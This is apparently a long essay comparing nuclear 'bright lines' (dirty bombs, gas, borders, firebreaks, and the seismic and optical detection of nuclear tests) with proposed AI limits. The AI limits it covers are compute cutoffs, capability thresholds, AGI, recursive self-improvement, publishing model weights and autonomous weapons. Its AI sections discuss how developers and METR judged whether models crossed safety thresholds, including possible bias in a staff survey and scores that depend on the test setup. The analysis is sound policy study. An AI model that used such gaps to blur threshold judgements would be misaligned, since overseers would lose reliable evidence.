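A radiological weapon, or dirty bomb, uses ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material. There is no growing chain reaction, so the explosion is not nuclear. But it leaves contamination, which many people associate with nuclear weapons, so two governments that had both promised "no nuclear weapons" could discover that they disagreed about whether the promise covered dirty bombs.

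Past events suggest that most governments would judge whether a weapon's use was nuclear by whether it caused a nuclear explosion. In 1966 an American bomber broke up over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosive in two of its hydrogen bombs went off when they hit the ground. This spread plutonium over nearby farmland, but nobody counts it as a nuclear explosion. In 2023 President Putin tried to broaden what counts as nuclear by saying that British depleted uranium tank shells for Ukraine had a "nuclear component". Depleted uranium is a dense, weakly radioactive metal, and American tanks had fired such shells in the 1991 Gulf War. Britain replied that the shells had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

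Experiments with almost no nuclear yield are harder to classify, because there is no smallest amount of energy at which fission becomes an explosion. During the United States' moratorium on nuclear tests between 1958 and 1961, its scientists ran experiments in which fission released no more energy than a few pounds of TNT.

Physicists can still draw a natural line at the point where each nucleus that splits causes, on average, more than one other to split, so that the reaction grows. The United States uses this standard to interpret the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Outsiders may have great trouble detecting whether a small, sealed experiment crossed that line.

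This grey area matters much more for a ban on testing than for the nuclear threshold, because no army would choose a nuclear warhead to produce an explosion equal to a few pounds of TNT. An exception would arise if a government fired a nuclear warhead in war and it failed, only scattering plutonium. The victim would have to decide whether the attack had crossed the line even though there was no nuclear explosion, and neither side would have a precedent for what to expect.

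### Gas, borders and nationality

Enemies have treated a small amount of gas as different from none, as they have with nuclear weapons. The European countries that fought the Second World War without using gas had all signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned chemical weapons in war, but Schelling argues, in extracts published by Isegoria, that this doesn't explain their restraint. The protocol gave them a rule they could keep if they wished, enforced only by the threat that the other side would use gas too.

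Gas also shows that a line against using a weapon can hold even when the weapon is not especially destructive. After the First World War, supporters of chemical weapons argued that such weapons killed fewer people than high explosives. Goddard and Larkin note that gas nevertheless came to seem illegitimate, partly because people associated it with poison. Schelling remarks that Eisenhower's reasoning about bullets would have applied equally well to gas, but that as far as anyone knows, Eisenhower never proposed using gas when he was supreme commander in Europe.

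A reader's comment under the Isegoria post gives a more mundane explanation. Gas depended on the weather, mostly just forced enemy gunners to work in masks, and competed for transport with high-explosive shells, which were always useful. This probably explains some of the restraint, but it fits less well with Iwo Jima, where Roosevelt's advisers saw an advantage in using gas.

Borders have even less physical basis than weapons. *Arms and Influence* calls the Yalu, which separates North Korea from Manchuria, doubly distinctive because it was both a river and a national boundary. But it adds that a line of latitude can serve when an arbitrary line is needed, since the same lines are "on everybody's map". Schelling thought that if General MacArthur had conquered all of North Korea, even he could not have argued that going just a little way into China hardly mattered.

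The Yalu also shows the limits of a clear line. American ground troops did not cross it to invade China, but China entered the war anyway. In Isegoria's extracts, Schelling attributes this mainly to China's need to stop the United States from conquering all of Korea, and he finds no particular incident that set it off. The river was an obvious boundary for each side to keep the fighting within, and it helped confine the war once China was in, but it did not remove China's objection to an American army on the other bank.

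Limits based on nationality work in a similar way. Schelling observed that the United States could supply Israel with ammunition during a war, but that sending a single company of American infantry would look like greater participation than sending $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts. A participant in Cold War crisis games told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that there was then a "very strong tradition" that Soviet and American troops should never shoot at each other. He gave this tradition as one reason players found it surprisingly hard to invent a crisis that led to nuclear use.

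Governments could get around the rule about nationality, however, if all sides agreed to overlook violations. China called its soldiers in Korea volunteers. Soviet pilots fought American pilots there in planes with Chinese and North Korean markings, and the US government knew but kept quiet. Schelling noted that nothing obliged the United States to take notice of Russian pilots in a limited war. Nationality is much easier to disguise or ignore than a nuclear explosion.

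### Brodie's objection

By the early 1960s American strategists were calling the gap between conventional and nuclear war a "firebreak", after the strips foresters clear to stop a fire from spreading. Its best-known advocate was Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon official. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) reports that he told military planners the United States needed non-nuclear forces able to hold off a conventional attack.

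The strongest critic of this policy, Bernard Brodie, had helped to create the idea behind it. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Nuclear Conventional Firebreaks* traces the firebreak to his 1946 judgement that the chief purpose of military forces must from then on be to avert wars. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, Brodie (1965) still agreed that nuclear weapons differed from others in kind, and thought it "flagrantly insensitive" to call them just another weapon. But he objected to treating the distinction as a barrier that would control a war by itself.

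Brodie thought the decision to use nuclear weapons should depend on what the enemy seemed to want. A probe that the enemy would abandon at the first sign of resistance called for a different response from a determined invasion, whatever weapons were involved. Firebreak supporters argued that a limit on the size of nuclear weapons would fail because the enemy could mistake or deliberately exaggerate the size of a bomb and reply with a larger one. Brodie complained that they never seemed to ask whether the enemy would want to escalate. An enemy terrified of a larger war might have good reason to play the incident down. Brodie thought that using or threatening to use a few nuclear weapons could stop a war from growing at least as easily as it could make the war grow.

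Brodie also pointed out that a firebreak works only if the enemy believes in it, and Soviet military writers at the time did not seem to. He considered this lucky for the United States. He thought the Soviet Union backed down quickly in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because its leaders regarded any fighting with Americans as extremely dangerous. If they had trusted both sides to keep a small war conventional, they might have held out longer.

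Schelling's account already answers much of Brodie's objection. A shared line is one way enemies learn each other's intentions. When a government that could gain by using nuclear weapons holds back, its enemy has some evidence that it wants the war to stay limited. The enemy would find it much harder to conclude this from a bomb that was merely smaller than it could have been. Under Brodie's alternative, leaders would have to judge intentions correctly during a crisis, yet he himself wrote that expert knowledge of Soviet thinking reached policymakers with "some delay and distortion".

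The Soviet Union was also a less convincing example than he supposed. Schelling points out that throughout the 1960s the Soviet government officially denied that a European war could stay non-nuclear, yet spent heavily on forces for fighting a non-nuclear war there, including aircraft that could carry conventional bombs. Soviet leaders were apparently preparing to fight without nuclear weapons, since this equipment would have been useless if every war was bound to become nuclear.

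Nobody has direct evidence on whether a war could stay limited after a few nuclear explosions. President Kennedy said in December 1962 that there was "no way to prevent escalation" after the first use. A policy brief from Pacific Forum claims that in Cold War simulations, no war that began with tactical nuclear weapons ended at that level. Players in a simulation don't lose their own cities, so this is only weak evidence of what real leaders would do, but it is some reason not to rely on small nuclear strikes to calm a war down.

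None of these replies resolves Brodie's worry about fighting below the nuclear line. The more each side trusts the other not to use nuclear weapons, the safer a large conventional war may look to both. Brodie noted that China entered the Korean War after watching the United States fight for five months, sometimes desperately, without using nuclear weapons, and he thought this might have influenced China's decision. The 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan is consistent with his worry, but it is equally consistent with the opposite view, that fear of crossing the line ended the fighting.

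## Sharp breaks and gradual change in AI

Unlike a promise to use no nuclear weapons, most proposed AI lines need a threshold, because they limit things that vary by degree, such as computing power or skill. A few proposals concern an act that somebody either performs or doesn't. These are closer to the nuclear case, but each has a difficulty that "no nuclear weapons" avoids.

### Counting computation

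AI laws often set cutoffs by training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

An engineer can estimate the total from the model itself. A language model learns by predicting text in short pieces, or tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. So

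training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Those two figures imply about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The total can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their actual speed and by how long they run. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16,000 chips would take about ten weeks to do the same work.

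Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its cutoff at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10²⁶ as the cutoff for required reporting to the federal government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The computation used to train Llama 3.1 was almost four times the European cutoff and less than half the Californian one.

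Both cutoffs are powers of ten. Players in Schelling's written-limits exercise who had decided to limit training compute would probably write a power of ten too, but they would have to guess which one.

They would also have to agree on what to count. The European total includes computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data. California's definition covers the original training run and later modifications to the model but does not mention such data. The difference matters in practice. Anthropic, for example, used data generated by other models to train Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the two models.

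A model does not change abruptly when its training compute passes a cutoff such as 10²⁵ operations. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a standard measure of a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. By that formula, 10% more compute lowers the error by about half a percent, and ten times more lowers it by about 11%. A model trained with just under the cutoff is therefore practically the same as one trained with just over it.

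Particular skills can appear more suddenly than this. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if it completes all of them. If its success rate on each step rises from 70% to 90%, its success rate on the whole task jumps from 3% to 35%. A person who needs the whole task done would notice the difference, although some researchers dismiss such jumps as a product of the scoring. The jumps don't provide a natural cutoff, because different tasks become feasible at different amounts of compute.

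As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold also corresponds to a higher level of capability. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations when the AI Act came into force in August 2024 would take less than 10²⁴ by December 2026. Developers can then build increasingly capable models without reaching the threshold. The Commission can change the number, but each change reopens the question of where to set it.

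Training compute is still useful to a regulator because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when there is no model to test. Officials can then use the number to decide which models to look at more closely, and the AI Act lets them add a model below the cutoff or accept a developer's case that one above it is not so risky. A cutoff can unravel when several enforcers must act together, but a single authority that can impose fines by itself avoids this problem. The problem would return if a group of governments had promised to punish any state that trained a model above 10²⁵ operations, and one of them trained a model at what looked like 1.1 × 10²⁵.

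### Judging what a model can do

A capability threshold applies directly to what people fear a model could do, so better algorithms don't change its meaning. But somebody has to judge whether a model has reached it.

In early 2026 Anthropic had to make such a judgement about its model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's safety policy required extra precautions for any model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic". Its staff had written automated tests to rule out this ability, but the model passed most of them. On one set of research tasks, it scored 0.612 against a cutoff of 0.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult" and says the decision rested mainly on a survey of sixteen technical staff.

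In the survey, Anthropic asked whether better tools and supporting software could, within three months, make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, whose work might be unusually easy to automate, so this time the company included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. It did not decide in advance how many "yes" answers would count as crossing the threshold.

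Eleven of the sixteen said replacement was unlikely within three months. Three said it was likely with the improvements, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers, because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with these. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that each of the five had either judged a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold.

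METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question again, so the accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have ticked the same box. METR also noted that staff could see from the survey's title and opening that it would help decide whether to rule the threshold out, and that following up only the worrying answers could push the result in one direction. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

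METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It considered the survey too weak to support that conclusion and relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation.

Two months later Anthropic surveyed eighteen staff about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents, but this time it did not. The share of worrying initial answers was about the same as in February. The two surveys were too small to show whether the stronger model was closer to the threshold.

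By then the company had also changed the threshold, which would now be met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerated progress, for example by doubling its pace. For the first condition, Anthropic's September system card gives the most weight to staff's everyday experience of working with the model. That may well be better evidence than a test that has become too easy for the model, but outsiders cannot repeat it.

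The second condition soon produced a borderline case. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. The two organisations had much of the same evidence and a cooperative relationship, yet they could not say which side of the threshold the company was on, and rival governments would have less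 shared evidence and less cooperation.

### Why the reading depends on the test

Public benchmarks, like staff surveys, can leave room for judgement. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

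The setup is the software around a model, which shows it each problem, stores its notes and passes on its moves. If governments had agreed to ban any model that scored above 80%, GPT-6.2 Astra would have been banned under one setup and allowed under another. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so which of the two models ranks higher also depends on which GPT-6.2 Astra result is used.

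Anthropic met the same problem with Opus 4.6. One of its tests asks a model to make a piece of code run faster, and the company estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. The model's best speedup was 190-fold with the standard setup and 427-fold with an experimental one. A developer who tests with a mediocre setup will therefore understate what a model can do. If someone else later finds a better setup, the model could cross the threshold after its release without being changed.

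An index built from many benchmarks depends less on any one test, but its scores are still quite uncertain. On such an index in Anthropic's September system card, Mythos 5 scored 159.5, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0. The margin of error for each runs from below 159 to above 165. A cutoff at 160 would put Mythos 5 below the line and the other two above it, although the margins are too wide to reliably separate any of the three.

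### Whether general intelligence is a milestone

A ban on building artificial general intelligence (AGI) seems not to depend on test scores, because it prohibits a kind of system. AGI usually means AI that can match or beat people at a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at any task.

In 2025, after some commentators had called OpenAI's o3 model a form of AGI, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that AGI is not a milestone. They used nuclear weapons as an "anti-analogy". The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because an explosion leaves no doubt that the bomb works, and because the bomb immediately affected the war and world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AGI to have neither an unmistakable sign of success nor such immediate effects.

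Their first reason is that every type of definition fails as a marker. OpenAI's 2018 definition required systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This describes the state of the economy, which depends on laws and on how employers organise work, so nobody can check it by testing a system in a laboratory. For example, whether AI can outdo a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Other definitions require humanlike understanding, which researchers have no good way to observe. Most rely on benchmarks, and developers can build a system that beats a benchmark but isn't useful elsewhere.

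They also expect the effects to arrive slowly. Businesses took decades to reorganise around electricity and computers, and annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3%. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what people allow it to do. If people decide how much power to grant, no level of capability marks the point where control becomes impossible.

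The label "AGI" is still as unsettled as they predicted. Ethan Mollick, a prominent commentator on AI, described o3 as "jagged AGI" in 2025, meaning it was superhuman at some things and poor at others. In November 2026 he used the phrase again for Claude Fable 5.2, a far stronger model that, according to Mowshowitz, had solved two open problems in theoretical physics. If AGI were a visible threshold, a year and a half of rapid progress should have made it easier to tell whether anyone had crossed it.

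The argument that AI's effects will be slow is less convincing when applied to danger. A whole industry has to reorganise before AI transforms it, but a small group that wanted help with a biological weapon would not have to wait for anyone else. People are also withholding power from AI less reliably than the distinction between capability and power might suggest. One danger Anthropic tracks comes from AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The company judged in both April and September 2026 that its own models fit this description.

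The nuclear analogy also compares building AI with detonating a nuclear weapon, but building nuclear weapons is itself gradual and often hidden. South Africa built six and dismantled them before it told the world in 1993. An AGI ban would limit development, so it is more like efforts to stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons than like the rule against using them.

### Research that speeds itself up

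Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that they might be wrong on one point, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research even faster. They accepted that this could bring some sudden changes in AI's effects, and they wanted early warning of it. They also pointed out that recursive self-improvement and AGI could each arrive without the other.

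A calculation with invented numbers shows why this might be a real break. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, but discoveries get harder, so each generation takes k times as much research as the one before. Each generation then takes k/2 times as long as the last. If k is 3 and the first generation takes 12 months, the next two take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down even though AI is helping. If k is 1.5, the next two take 9 months and a little under 7, and the intervals keep shrinking. An unlimited number of generations would theoretically fit into 48 months, but shortages of chips or the time that experiments take would interrupt this much earlier.

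The two cases differ in kind, and the boundary between them is at k = 2. A nuclear chain reaction has a similar boundary between dying out and growing. But a chain reaction in a bomb is over in about a millionth of a second, so there is no doubt about which side of the boundary it was on. In AI research, the first sign of crossing the boundary might be a generation that took 9 months instead of 18, which a lucky discovery or a delayed product could also explain.

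The best evidence from 2026 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

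Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

The estimate is imprecise. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included models from other companies. Much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear right answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

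Anthropic had also read its own benchmark data differently in September. Its system card describes Mythos Preview as a one-time jump that raised the trend line, after which progress continued at the old rate. A single jump and a lasting increase in pace can look similar for the first few models. Even a lasting doubling of the pace would not show that k is below 2, because self-acceleration requires the pace to keep rising. METR's findings make self-acceleration more plausible than it was in 2025, but they don't establish it.

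If a limit relied on this break, it might be too late to stop by the time the break was obvious. Anthropic says it wants its threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before the acceleration becomes extreme, so it had to go back to a cutoff, such as a doubling of the pace.

### Publishing a model's weights

Publishing a model's weights is a much more definite act. While a company keeps the weights on its own computers, it can give users different levels of access. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but the public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. Anthropic can later tighten the restrictions on either model.

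A developer makes a model's weights public at a particular time, and anyone can confirm the release by downloading the file. After that, other people can copy the weights and train the safeguards away. The developer cannot reverse the release, because no one can recall every copy.

Some cases are harder to classify. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Governments would have to decide whether a company breaks the rule when its weights leak or a thief publishes them. Developers can also pass on some of a model's abilities by training a smaller model on its answers and publishing only the smaller one. Like a warhead that fails and scatters plutonium, these cases complicate the category but don't make it useless.

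The main difficulty is deciding which weights the rule should cover. A ban on publishing any weights would be as simple as "no nuclear weapons", but it would forbid the release of thousands of harmless models. It would also have no history of restraint to build on, since Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have published powerful models for years. A ban on publishing only dangerous models would be easier to justify, but it would again require a capability threshold, and someone would have to choose the test and the score. The nuclear rule needs no threshold because people accept that even the smallest nuclear weapon counts.

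Publishing a model is a clear act, but the capability of published models can rise gradually. A developer could publish a model slightly more capable than the best one already available and reasonably argue that it had changed very little. The next developer could say the same. Each release would be public and permanent, but none would be dramatic enough to mark the end of restraint.

### Taking the human out of a decision to kill

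Many people see a moral difference in kind between a person deciding to kill and a machine killing without a human decision. The distinction also looks binary, since a human either approves each attack or does not.

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer explain in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021) why campaigners have found it hard to draw a line against autonomous weapons. Earlier campaigns succeeded against landmines and blinding lasers, which are types of weapon that a treaty can describe and ban. Autonomy, however, is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, including drones, tanks and ships' guns, all of which can also work without it.

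An attack involves finding a possible target, identifying it, following it, choosing it over others and firing. Software can take over any of these steps, and soldiers may change which ones it handles during a battle. A drone might send video to a human pilot until the enemy jams its radio link, then finish the attack by itself. An update could add this ability to thousands of drones without changing how they look, while no comparable change can turn a conventional bomb into a nuclear one.

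Weapons with some of these functions are also old. Acoustic torpedoes in the Second World War steered themselves towards the noise of a ship's propellers. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without waiting for a person. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which covers a good deal of existing equipment. In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition, limited to weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off once they had started. So two governments could both promise not to use autonomous weapons and mean almost entirely different weapons.

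Human control over an AI system is a matter of degree, even when a person must approve each decision. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with intelligence officers, that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked as a target. The Israeli military disputed this account and said its analysts check targets independently. If the report is right, a human approved each attack but may have decided little. A rule requiring "meaningful" human control would exclude such cases only if governments agreed on how much time and information make control meaningful.

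A line is still possible even if it doesn't depend on a type of weapon. Soviet and American leaders treated direct combat between their troops as a line, and that depended on the soldiers' nationality. A limit on autonomy would be clearer if it covered fewer doubtful cases. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would not affect Phalanx and similar defences against missiles. But a machine that attacks vehicles will often kill the people inside them, so even this ban would have to define what counts as the target.

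A rule that only a human may order the use of nuclear weapons has fewer doubtful cases. It concerns one decision in each of nine chains of command, and no government has announced that it would let software make that decision. The remaining doubt is about how much software might influence the human who decides. A president with a few minutes to respond to a warning might simply accept a computer's recommendation, and the order would still formally have come from a human.

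## How a nuclear explosion is detected, and how an AI crossing would be

If a nuclear warhead exploded, several countries would have instrument readings within minutes, whereas if a government let software make its launch decisions, its rivals might never find out. Two enemies can rely on a shared limit only if each expects to learn of a breach, so the nuclear threshold is strong partly because explosions are easy to detect. The evidence is strongest for an explosion in the open air and weakest for a small one deep underground. Detection therefore supports the rule against nuclear use more than the ban on testing, because armies would use the weapons above ground, while states now test them underground.

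### Why the fireball flashes twice

A nuclear explosion in the lower atmosphere gives off two pulses of light, one extremely short and one about a hundred times longer. *Light Flash Produced by an Atmospheric Nuclear Explosion* (Barasch, 1979) explains the pattern using a 19-kiloton test in Nevada in 1952.

Within a millionth of a second, the explosion heats the bomb's material to around ten million degrees. The material gives off X-rays, which the nearest few metres of air absorb. That air reaches about a million degrees and expands behind a shock wave, a thin shell of highly compressed air. The shell glows intensely but is opaque, so an observer sees only its surface.

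The shell's surface grows as it expands, but it also dims as it runs into cold air. At first the growth matters more, and the light peaks about 0.3 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) after detonation. Then the cooling matters more, and by 12 milliseconds the fireball is 200 metres across and comparatively dim. As the shell cools further, it becomes transparent and lets out light from the much hotter air inside. The light climbs to a second peak at about 130 milliseconds and fades as the interior cools. This longer pulse carries about 99% of the light energy.

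Larger explosions take longer to go through these stages, so the timing gives an estimate of the yield. The design of the weapon hardly affects the pattern, because by then most of the fireball is air.

Some natural flashes are as powerful as the flash from a nuclear explosion and others last as long, but Barasch knew of none that matched it in both. To imitate a one-kiloton explosion, even the strongest lightning on record would have to be 400 times more energetic and last 100 times longer. Sensors that look for the double flash should therefore raise very few false alarms, which is important when a limit is rarely broken. The United States has had these sensors on satellites since the 1960s, and its GPS satellites now carry them.

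### Signals through rock, water and air

Cloud can weaken the flash and rock hides it, so monitors also need other signals. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. It has not entered into force, but the organisation set up to prepare for it, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network. The CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime* describes four methods of detection. The full network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and 307 of the 337 facilities had been certified by February 2026.

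| Method | Planned stations | What the stations pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Shock waves in the ground |
| Underwater sound | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean |
| Low-frequency sound | 60 | Sound waves in the air, too low for people to hear |
| Radioactive material | 80 | Particles from an explosion and, at half the stations, gases |

Seismic stations are the main way to detect underground tests. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other. Explosions therefore tend to produce strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their path, and weaker shear waves, which move it from side to side. Comparing the two helps analysts tell an explosion from an earthquake, and they use the waves' arrival times at several stations to work out where it happened.

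Eleven stations are enough for the oceans because sound can travel thousands of kilometres in a layer of water that traps it. When the Argentine submarine San Juan sank in 2017, two of the network's stations, one in the Atlantic and one in the Indian Ocean, picked up a sound from the area. Low-frequency sound from an explosion in the atmosphere also travels far because air absorbs little of it.

None of these waves proves that an explosion was nuclear, since a large enough chemical explosion produces similar ones. Radioactive material can prove it, because fission leaves characteristic products. Rock traps most of them after an underground test, but xenon, a gas that reacts with almost nothing, may seep to the surface. This evidence arrives slowly because the wind has to carry it to a monitoring station. A station in Canada picked up xenon from North Korea's first test, in October 2006, about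 two weeks after the explosion. By contrast, the CTBTO says governments received the time, place and magnitude of North Korea's declared tests within two hours.

The network can identify a test explosion of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield at Hiroshima, according to a CTBTO statement (2026). It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The lowest setting of the American B61-12 bomb is 300 tons, so the network might miss a secret underground test at that yield.

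It is hard to imagine an army using the same bomb in war without anyone noticing. It would explode among or above the enemy's soldiers, ships or cities, and the victim would usually want the world to know. Perhaps the least visible use would be a nuclear depth charge that destroyed a submarine in mid-ocean and left no witnesses, but water carries sound so well that this explosion would be among the easiest for distant instruments to detect.

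### The flash of September 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American satellite, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. The light dipped after 5 milliseconds and peaked again after 53, about as expected from an explosion of a few kilotons. No government has admitted to a test there. Historians have most often suspected Israel, possibly with help from South Africa.

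The satellite carried two light sensors of different sensitivity. Their readings agreed well during the first pulse but diverged during the second. Readings of a distant source should have agreed throughout, so the divergence suggested that the light came from something near the satellite. The White House appointed eight scientists under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to investigate. In 1980 they concluded that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". They suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. By then, the Vela satellites had recorded about a hundred other unexplained signals.

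Many American officials and scientists disagreed, according to studies published by the National Security Archive (2006). A CIA-sponsored panel had already judged in October 1979 that the flash was probably a nuclear test. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) published the panel's findings. A senior intelligence official later called the White House study a "whitewash" shaped by political considerations, according to the History News Network.

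Later work has strengthened the case for a test. Wright and De Geer, in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, note that readings from the two sensors on another Vela satellite also drifted apart during a confirmed French explosion in 1974, though the drift began later. They add that most debris from a meteoroid would have flown away from the sensors' field of view. In a companion paper, De Geer and Wright (2018) argue that radioactive iodine in the thyroids of some Australian sheep was consistent with fallout from a small test, and that underwater sound recordings also support the case for one.

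A nuclear test now looks like the better explanation, but some doubt remains. Two other working Vela satellites and two early-warning satellites recorded nothing, perhaps because of cloud or because they were pointed elsewhere, and much of the original data is still secret. The signature was nearly unique to nuclear explosions, but it could still be disputed because only one ageing satellite recorded it and that satellite's two sensors disagreed. The doubt was also convenient for the US government, which would have faced pressure to respond if it had confirmed an Israeli test. The Ruina panel's conclusion relieved some of that pressure.

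### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

A 2026 dispute concerned a much weaker signal. On 6 February the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that he also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. DiNanno said China had muffled its explosions by setting them off in large underground cavities, which weakens the shock that reaches the surrounding rock. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

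The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had recorded nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and the magnitude as 2.75. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) notes that ten documented Chinese tests in the 1990s had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5. The CTBTO then said that its network had recorded two very small events around 9:18, twelve seconds apart, but they were far too weak for it to determine the cause from these data alone.

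A rough calculation shows why the accusation was hard to dismiss and also hard to prove. A formula that seismologists fitted to Soviet tests in hard rock is

magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to about 5 tons of TNT, although the formula is less reliable for explosions this small. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that setting off an explosion in a rock cavity might reduce its apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The signal could therefore have come from a muffled nuclear explosion of 100 to 200 tons. It could also have come from a few tons of ordinary explosive in a mine, or from a small earthquake.

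OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", while NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. NORSAR's head of seismology agreed that the balance of waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and natural earthquakes can look similar under those conditions.

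Other evidence didn't settle the matter. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in pictures of the test site. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data with a more sensitive method that looks for signals shaped like those of known earlier events. The search found 30 weak events in the region over three days, 12 of them on the day of the alleged test. Their timing suggested that most came from mining and other industry. An analyst would still have to check these automatic results, but they suggest that faint tremors are not unusual there.

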